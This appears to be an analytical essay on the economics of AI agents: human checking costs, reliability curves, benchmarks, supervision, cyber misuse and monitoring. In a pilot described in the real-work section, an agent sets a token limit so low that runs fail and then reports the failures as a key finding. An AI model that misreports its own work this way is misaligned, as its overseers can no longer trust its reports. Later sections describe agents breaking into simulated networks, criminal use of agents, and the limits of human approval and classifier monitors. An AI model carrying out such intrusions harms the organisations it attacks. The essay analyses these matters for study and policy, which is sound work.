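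Firm counts also leave out anyone who automates work without starting a business, such as a salaried employee who hands half their job to agents. They don't include wrenchatwork's side projects either.

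## Reliability and the cost of checking

At $120 an hour, the time wrenchatwork spent rebuilding two side projects was worth about 30 times as much as the subscriptions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At $60 an hour, that time is worth about $5,200 a month, or 26 times the price of a $200 plan. Some of it goes into deciding what to build, so the figure doesn't prove that checking the work limits people more than paying for it does. Whether it does depends on how long a check takes and how often the agent gets the work right.

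### The cost of an accepted task

Cost per success ignores the time of the person who decides whether an attempt succeeded. Including it gives

cost per accepted task = (*c* + *w* × *v*) / *p*

where *c* is the compute cost of one attempt, *w* is the checker's hourly wage, *v* is the time a check takes in hours, and *p* is the share of attempts that the checker accepts.

Suppose an attempt costs $3 in compute, a check takes 15 minutes at $60 an hour, and the person accepts 70% of attempts. An attempt and its check together cost $3 + $15 = $18, so each accepted task costs $18/0.7, or about $26. If compute became 13 times cheaper, the cost per accepted task would fall only to about $22.

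| Change | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|
| None | $25.71 |
| Compute 13 times cheaper | $21.76 |
| Acceptance rate up from 70% to 90% | $20.00 |
| Checking time halved | $15.00 |
| Checking time cut to one minute | $5.71 |
| Checking time cut to one minute and compute 13 times cheaper | $1.76 |

If a person's time costs $60 an hour, each minute of checking costs $1. Compute costs more than checking only when a run costs more than $1 for each minute spent checking it.

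Checking also limits how much of a subscription a person can use. In December, Anthropic's $200 plan included $11,726 of Opus 5.5 a month at list price, enough for about 3,900 attempts at $3 each. Checking each one for 15 minutes would take 977 hours, more than the roughly 730 hours in a month. OpenAI's $200 plan covered about 1,500 such attempts with GPT-6.2 Sol, which would take 374 hours to check, more than two full-time jobs.

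The cost of checking can change which model is cheaper to use. On the legal assignments in Harvey LAB-AA, GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.92 per attempt and passed 11.1% of the time, which works out to $17 per success. GPT-6.2 Astra cost $6.35 per attempt and passed 15% of the time, or $42 per success. If someone paid $60 an hour needs half an hour to check each attempt, the total per accepted assignment is $288 with Sol and $242 with Astra. Astra is cheaper once a check costs more than about $11, because its higher pass rate means fewer failed attempts to check.

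For the heaviest users, compute can still cost more than people. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's AI use in October was worth about twice a junior researcher's salary, so the compute would cost more than a junior researcher employed full time to check its output. Few individuals spend close to that much.

The formula leaves out the time needed to write instructions, which makes agents look cheaper than they are. It also treats a rejected attempt as worthless, which makes agents look more expensive than they are, since a person can often tell the agent what to fix. And it assumes the checker never makes a mistake. If the person in the example missed one in five of the bad attempts, they would accept 76% of all attempts instead of 70%, and about 8% of the accepted work would be bad.

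### Letting software do the checking

When automatic tests can determine whether work is acceptable, the person may need only a minute to look at the result. The cost per accepted task in the example then falls from $26 to under $6, and a 13-fold cut in the price of compute lowers the total by 69% instead of 15%. Falling prices therefore help most with work that software can check, which is probably one reason programming agents caught on first.

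Tests help less if the person still has to read whatever passes. Suppose the tests reject every bad attempt, so the person reads only good ones. Each accepted task then needs one 15-minute check ($15) and an average of 1/0.7 attempts ($4.29), for a total of $19.29. That is only $6 less than without tests. Skipping the final reading saves much more but is riskier, as Cloudflare learned when outsiders found security flaws in vinext that its tests had missed.

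Computer-checked proofs come closest to removing human checking. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, in Lean. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. As with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, nobody has to read either version. People only need to confirm that the formal statement and any definitions it relies on match the conjecture. At ten seconds a line, reading the original would take about 48,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work, and reading the short version would take about five weeks.

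Most work has no such formal statement. A client can't write down in advance everything that would make a logo or a market report acceptable, so someone has to check the result.

### How failure grows with task length

Longer tasks tend to take longer to check, and agents fail at them more often. Before his work on hourly costs, Ord proposed a simple model of this in 2025, based on METR's data. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its chance of success falls exponentially:

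chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the task's length in human working time and *h* is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is METR's time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. The model would fit if a long task were a chain of steps, any one of which could make the whole task fail.

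Gus Hamilton later reanalysed the data with a more flexible formula, known as a Weibull model:

chance of success = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the failure rate falls the longer an agent works without failing. Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models of the time and 0.37 for people. The table shows what those values imply.

| Task length | Constant failure rate (κ = 1) | Agents (κ = 0.7) | People (κ = 0.37) |
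|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the half-life | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| The half-life | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the half-life | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| Four times the half-life | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| Eight times the half-life | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

Both models fit METR's data about equally well, because they differ most on very long tasks, where there are few measurements. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right. A falling failure rate makes sense for people, who learn about a task as they work on it. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* found that agents using AI models from 2024 beat human experts on machine-learning research problems when both had two hours, but the experts did better with eight.

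On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published newer estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks without human help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the failure rate were constant over the length of a task, doubling the length would square the chance of success, and the agents would have completed only 21% (0.46²) of the longer tasks. In March, success also fell less than a constant rate would predict, from 23% on the shorter tasks to 13% on the longer ones, rather than to 5%.

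This pattern could appear even if agents don't get more reliable as they work, because some kinds of task may be much easier than others. Suppose agents complete 80% of the shorter tasks of one kind and 12% of another, with equal numbers of each. The average is 46%. If both kinds had constant failure rates, doubling the length would give success rates of 64% and 1.4%, for an average of 33%, close to what OpenAI measured. Researchers may also give agents only the long tasks that seem likely to succeed.

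The shape of the curve matters for short tasks too, because people can skip checking only when failures are rare. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 35 minutes if its failure rate were constant. With κ at 0.7, that limit would fall to about six minutes. An agent with a long time horizon may therefore still need checking on small jobs.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's October figures help explain the gap. A constant failure rate fitted to the 46% result would put the 80% point at roughly 50 minutes, but the Weibull model fitted to both results puts it at about ten minutes, much closer to Naam's estimate of 16.

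Some of the gap may come from how the task lengths were measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert on that particular code. Tasks that nobody could complete as written also make an 80% threshold harder to reach. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80%. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure for such tasks and says his overall conclusions barely change.

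Checking partway through a job can make up for poor reliability. In Ord's model, an agent with a five-hour half-life completes a 24-hour job 3.6% of the time, so it needs an average of 28 attempts. If the job splits into 12 two-hour pieces, the agent completes each piece 76% of the time and needs an average of about 16 two-hour attempts to finish the job. Compute costs fall about 21-fold, and the person does about 16 short checks instead of 28 long ones. But many jobs don't split cleanly, and a mistake in an early piece may not show until a later one.

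### How agents do on real work

Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the task requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. Someone who read only the conclusion could easily have believed that finding.

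Fable 5.1 did pass one task, making a basic chart. Its first attempt is usually acceptable, so Hong and colleagues removed the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none of the six met the employee standard.

If nobody accepts any of the work without changes, the formula gives an infinite cost, which is too high because a person can often fix a flawed draft faster than they could do the task from scratch. For such work, it is more useful to compare the time needed to check and correct the draft with the time needed to do the whole task by hand.

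The success rate of OpenAI's agents varies widely by type of work. According to TechRadar, they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks, 43% of research infrastructure tasks and 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

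The Remote Labor Index measures AI agents against a client's standard on real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and data analysis, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 6.3%. The best agent had scored 2.5% when the test came out eight months earlier.

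Part of the rise may come from a better harness. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that agents could operate more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each result, and the first agent then revised its work. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 with 5.1 and 5.2, so the best rate today may be higher.

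An agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time can still save time. Suppose a project would take a person 24 hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes one hour. On average, each attempt saves 0.158 × 24 = 3.8 hours of work and requires one hour of checking, even if the person has to start from scratch after every failure. On a 20-minute task with a 15-minute check, even a 70% success rate would lose time, because each attempt would save only 14 minutes of work on average.

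GDPval produces much higher scores. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI designed this benchmark around 44 occupations, with tasks based on the work of professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience. The company Mercor has extended it with tasks that model developers haven't seen:

| Model | Original GDPval | Mercor's extension |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
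| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 has the lowest score on the original tasks and the highest on the new ones. If the new tasks were simply harder, the order would probably have changed less, so some developers may have tuned their models for the public test. That makes public GDPval scores a poor guide to how often a person will accept a model's work.

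GDPval also puts all the necessary information in the prompt, whereas workers usually have to find it. SemiAnalysis built GDPx to include that search. In one finance task, the model must find the facts about a buyout in about 2,000 files. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work in November and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis also notes that human experts grading a subset of GDPval tasks agreed only 71% of the time. The acceptance rate can therefore depend on who checks the work.

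Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that even high scores on these benchmarks wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. People would instead spend less time doing the work and more time delegating it.

People find it hard to judge how much time delegation saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or banned AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The AI tools in that trial were far weaker than today's. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that AI made returning developers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit,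 because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

### Succeeding every time

People can't stop checking a task just because an agent has done it correctly once. Suppose an agent does a job once a day for five days and gets it right 97% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that all five runs are right is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so about one week in seven would include at least one mistake.

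Real agents are much less consistent than that on everyday personal tasks. ShellBench tests them on jobs involving email, calendars, receipts and chats, some of which contain outdated information or phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. Across all models, about 10% of attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke a safety requirement. On one task, the agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time.

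Better models' mistakes can also be harder to find. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a June 2026 test on which Fable 5 led the other models but fully solved only 3% of tasks. Weak models missed files or produced unusable results, which a checker would notice quickly. Strong models met the obvious requirements but missed details that only emerged from combining several documents. A better model may therefore raise the acceptance rate without reducing the time each check takes.

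### Supervising several agents

One person can check an agent's work while other agents run. If each agent runs for *r* minutes and then needs *v* minutes of checking, one person can keep at most (*r* + *v*)/*v* agents busy. With 45-minute runs and 15-minute checks, that is four agents. Doubling the run length raises the limit to seven if checks take no longer. In practice the number is lower because agents finish at the same time and people lose time switching between jobs.

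OpenAI's researchers seem to be near this range. Gear Live (2026) reports that in mid-August the researchers' agents did about 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours a person worked, and that a growing share of researchers ran four or more agents at once. Fortune adds that only a few users seem comfortable with many agents, while most are more hesitant. These figures don't measure how many agents a person can follow without missing mistakes.

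In early 2026, Anthropic examined how people supervise Claude Code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. It found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.)

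These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing permission and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets it run has to step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic interprets the change as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The study doesn't show whether the interruptions caught the mistakes that mattered.

The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length over three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The increase didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks people had been giving the agent less freedom than it could handle. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of the study, adds that Claude Code required approval for each action by default at the time, so the increase may also reflect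 some users changing the settings to suit themselves.

Approving each action protects people only if they read what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests. By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean users are careless, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they review a few large decisions more carefully than hundreds of small ones.

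A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

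Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode let through, so the two together would have blocked 89.6%. The testers were working on a practice project, and people might be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer runs with fewer interruptions. Still, the gap between the testers and auto mode is very large. In August, the company made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

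Auto mode checks whether an action is safe, but a safe action can still produce bad work. AI systems are much less dependable at judging quality than safety. The Decoder reports that on the Remote Labor Index, AI judges gave scores up to almost three times as high as human evaluators. At that ratio, clients would reject nearly two-thirds or more of the projects the AI judge passed.

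## Misuse when skilled labour becomes cheap

Criminals can buy the same agents as everyone else, and they often spend less time checking the work, because it is usually obvious whether a break-in succeeded. The argument that cheap agents will lead to more misuse has four steps:

1. Some harms are rare because they take skilled labour that few people have or can hire.
2. Agents can do that labour.
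3. The price of a given ability falls sharply within months of its first appearance.
4. Many more people can therefore attempt the harm.

Cyberattack is the best test of this argument, because it needs few physical materials and researchers have measured how well agents do it.

### What scarce skill has prevented

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be so few that they concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. He thinks agents remove this limit because they are cheap enough to examine a small company's systems as closely as a bank's, so being obscure no longer protects anyone (Help Net Security, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, 2026).

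For a criminal who wants money, labour costs help determine how small a victim can be and still be worth attacking. Suppose a break-in costs $2,000 with a skilled person or $200 with an agent, and one in 20 ends in a payment. The average payment needed to cover those costs is then $40,000 with the skilled person and $4,000 with the agent.

| | Skilled person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per break-in | $2,000 | $200 |
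| Smallest worthwhile payment | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Smallest worthwhile payment, with $1,000 of other costs per break-in | $60,000 | $24,000 |

If labour is a criminal's only cost, a tenfold drop in its price makes it profitable to attack victims who can pay only a tenth as much. But criminals also have to negotiate with victims, launder the money and risk arrest, and cheaper tokens do little to help with these. If they add the equivalent of $1,000 to the cost of each break-in, the smallest payment that makes a break-in worthwhile falls only 2.5-fold.

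Many attacks also never needed rare skills. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites a figure from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. In attacks like these, agents mostly help by doing repetitive work. They can try every possible entry point at thousands of organisations, which a person could also do but would rarely find worth the time.

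### Access and performance effects

How much time defenders have to prepare depends partly on who gets a new ability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of getting more out of each dollar of computing: an access effect, where more developers can afford to train a model with a given ability, and a performance effect, where each developer can train a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, while other developers catch up on older ones.

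Pilz, Heim and Brown wrote about training models, but similar arithmetic applies to running them. If the cost of an ability falls by a constant factor each year, a person with a small budget has to wait

delay in years = ln(larger budget / smaller budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

before they can afford what a larger budget buys today. Suppose an attack costs $10,000 in tokens when it first becomes possible, and a lone offender can spend $100. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the offender waits two years. If it falls fivefold, the wait is nearly three years. At the 75-fold rate that Emberson and Roodman found for newly reached benchmark scores, it is just over a year.

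This delay helps defenders if the leading developer notices the ability and acts on it. The developer can warn others, limit who uses the model, and let defenders find and fix weaknesses before most attackers have anything comparable. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability. That level includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

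The delay can also be much shorter than the formula suggests, because an offender may be able to download a capable model instead of waiting for the original one to get cheaper. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models, which trail the frontier by some months, to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The performance effect does not protect against attackers who are already well funded. In November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, named China as the state best placed to use AI against critical British infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. China has repeatedly denied similar accusations.

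### A simulated break-in for $168

The clearest evidence that AI agents can do the skilled work of a cyberattack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A later version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

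AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and it has much stronger protection than the earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the agent to take control of the research part of the network and gave it no login details or further instructions. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

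AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The table takes its run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and its times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

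| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

At $120 an hour, $168 pays for 84 minutes of a programmer's time, and a skilled attacker would almost certainly need longer. *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley's blog post about the April results, estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours on the easier network, which would cost $1,750 to $2,625 at UK rates. Bowley put the cost of one success by Mythos at $2,900 to $3,500, so a person was still cheaper in spring. By December an agent could break into a harder network for about a twentieth of the Mythos cost. The comparison is rough, because Bowley had to guess what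 a Mythos run cost and the two networks differ in more than difficulty.

The fall from $429 to $168 between two versions of Astra also supports the claim that prices drop quickly, though much of it may come from OpenAI's lower list prices for the newer model. If AISI used list prices, those cuts alone would reduce the $429 to between $172 and $343, depending on how much of the bill was for cached input, whose price OpenAI cut the most.

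The cost per success may also be higher than $168. Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would raise the cost to $215. In addition, $168 is the median cost of a run, but the formula uses the average, which a few long runs could push above the median.

The more important omissions concern what the agents didn't have to do:

- They didn't have to get in from outside. A setup error let them reach internal systems directly, when AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing computers first.
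- They didn't have to get past the model's own safeguards, because AISI had them switched off.
- They didn't have to hide. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- They didn't have to profit from it. Gaining control of a network is only part of stealing data or extorting a company.

The network was small and unusual. It had no real users and no cloud services, one of its Windows security features was off, and its software lacked the latest updates. Haigh warned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

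Other features of the test may make the agents look weaker than they are. AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. Many real networks are also less secure than Zero Energy, which had none of the old, forgotten systems that companies accumulate. Haigh thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

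AI models still cannot do the most expert work. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' security skills. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, "Elite".

### Documented criminal use

Criminals were using agents well before these tests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a hacker who used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. In about a month, the operation hit at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. If all 17 received a demand in that range, the demands totalled between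 $1.3 million and $8.5 million, though the victims may have paid much less or nothing.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude carried out the operation from start to finish. OODA Loop quotes him as saying that one person can now do what once took a team. He was describing "a sophisticated actor", so the case shows an agent replacing a skilled criminal's colleagues, but not that a beginner could have done the same.

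Amazon's account of a later campaign is better evidence about beginners. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills who used several commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls, which control traffic between a network and the internet, in over 55 countries. One organisation can own several firewalls, so the number of victims may be lower. The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February 2026, averaging about 15 devices a day. The attacker found no new flaws in the firewalls, but AI let them exploit basic security mistakes on a large scale. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the campaign relied on management pages left open to the internet and on weak passwords with no second login step.

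By late 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. Several standalone harnesses, which security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks, connect a model to ordinary hacking tools. Security professionals developed them to test their clients' defences, and criminals have adopted them. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch found such frameworks running on 8,105 computers, some of which may belong to legitimate testers.

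The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes their low cost largely to the frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The best-known framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission (Martin, 2026). In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

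ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that organisations told the NCSC about more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from organisations recognising more of these attacks, since the NCSC published guidance that month on how to spot them.

One of the most serious incidents in November was an attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. The attack disrupted some online services, but payments continued, and by the end of the month investigators had found no evidence of lost customer data. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government has not named the attackers or the tools, so AI's role is still unclear.

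This is good evidence that attempts have increased, but much weaker evidence that more people are making them. State-backed groups and established extortion gangs use the frameworks too, and the figures would look the same if existing attackers had made more attempts. Of the cases above, only Amazon's clearly involves someone whose own skills would otherwise have limited them.

### Whether defenders gain as much

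Defenders can buy the same labour. At $168 a run, a company could have an agent attack its own network every month for about $2,000 a year in tokens. The company can also give the agent full access to its systems, which attackers lack, and no attacker can use a weakness once it is fixed. In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several leading models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of their research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems.

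The intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 22 September, software companies had issued security updates at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably.

Finding a weakness is only part of defending a network. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use agents more freely because they get a clear signal of success. A defender often can't tell whether a change has made the network safer. A bad security update can also shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve updates, whereas a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm.

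Checking therefore costs defenders more than attackers. If an engineer has to spend half an hour making sure that a $3 fix won't break anything, cheaper compute saves the company very little. An attacker whose agent can check whether an attempt worked gets almost all of the saving from cheaper compute on that part of the job.

People also slow the response once an attack begins. Agents can go from first entry to data theft in minutes. Roth points out that an alert may arrive within seconds, but the decision to take an important system offline can take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded from a briefing with more than 800 security chiefs that the hardest problems were organisational, such as approval chains that need a human signature and purchasing rules that prevent a company from adopting a new defence within two to four weeks.

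Chismon expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, but he doesn't think defence is hopeless. The current frameworks are easy to detect, although later ones may be harder to detect. Nearly everything the NCSC has seen so far exploits familiar weaknesses that ordinary good practice would prevent. Roth recommends removing any feature, account or connection that people don't need, which leaves agents less to search. The organisations most at risk are probably small ones without security staff. Attackers used to leave these alone mainly because they weren't worth an expert's time.

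Recorded harm may take a while to reflect any of this, because criminals need time to adopt new tools and victims may not discover a break-in for months. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant. These figures end just before the rise in AI-assisted attacks, so they can't show the effect of the newest models or of the frameworks' spread. In early November, Horne warned of a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

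A long gap between ability and harm could also mean that something other than skilled labour is limiting attacks. If most criminals are limited by how much money they can launder, or by victims who refuse to pay, cheaper break-ins will lead to more intrusions without a matching rise in income. Victims would still lose business and have to pay for repairs. This limit doesn't apply to attackers who want to spy or cause disruption, because they don't need to launder anything.

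### Fraud and biological weapons

The argument applies fairly well to fraud, where much of the labour is writing messages and holding conversations. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Korean IT workers who used AI to get jobs under false pretences, and it has a section on AI's growing use in other kinds of fraud. But fraud has never depended much on rare skills, so agents mainly increase its volume and fluency. A fraudster still needs an employer, bank or cryptocurrency exchange to hand over the money, and each has a chance to stop the payment.

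Cheaper AI helps less with making biological weapons than with cybercrime, because an agent's knowledge replaces only part of the work. Someone still has to obtain materials and handle them in a laboratory, where mistakes can be slow to discover and dangerous to the person who makes them. In a speech on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, described rogue actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons as an emerging risk that the service is tracking, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. Even a small increase in the number of capable people would matter more here than in cybercrime, because a single success could kill many people and the harm couldn't be undone with a software update.

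## Who can see and stop autonomous use

An agent that works for one person still leaves traces with the company that runs the model, the websites it visits, and possibly a separate company that owns the hardware. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that governing agents requires knowing who uses them, where, how and why. The paper examines three ways to find out: identifiers that show when an agent is involved, monitoring while it works, and logs that investigators can read afterwards. It does not call for immediate adoption, because these measures can harm privacy and concentrate power.

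Each party has only part of the picture:

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company running the model | The account and everything the model receives and produces | A request, an account or a whole model |
| Company renting out hardware | The customer, the number of chips and the hours used | The rented machines |
| Website or online service | An agent's requests to that service | Those requests |
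| Regulators and courts | What others record, report or hand over | A release or a sale, if the law allows it |

### Accounts and usage limits

An account ties an agent's activity to an email address and usually a payment card, but not always to a person. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that some services can trace actions only to a pseudonymous user. Shared and resold accounts make the real user even harder to identify.

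The proposed remedy is identity binding, which means verifying the legal identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only for legal action, much as a number plate lets the police find a driver without telling every passer-by the driver's name. But a large store of identity documents would attract thieves, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous would have to trust the intermediary.

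Usage limits restrict how much a person can do with a model, but not how dangerous each task is. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra's simulated break-in cost a median of $168 per run. In December, a $200 ChatGPT plan included $3,538 of Astra use a month, enough for about 21 runs. A limit low enough to prevent even one run would make the plan nearly useless for ordinary agent work. Limits are more useful against someone who wants to attack thousands of organisations, since that person would need many accounts or would run up a large API bill, and either might attract attention.

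### Automated monitoring

No company can have staff read every conversation, so companies use classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for harmful requests and answers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how this works for cybersecurity. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, it stops the model from responding, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, responds instead.

Some requests are hard to classify because they could help either an attacker or a defender. An engineer checking her own company's software for flaws may ask for the same thing as someone planning to break in. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more harmful requests but also interrupts more work. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 95%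 of early Fable 5 sessions ran without being passed to Opus. If close to 5% were passed to Opus, someone who started 100 sessions a month would have been interrupted in about five of them.

Even a very accurate monitor makes many mistakes when it covers enough people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 1.2 million false alarms a week.

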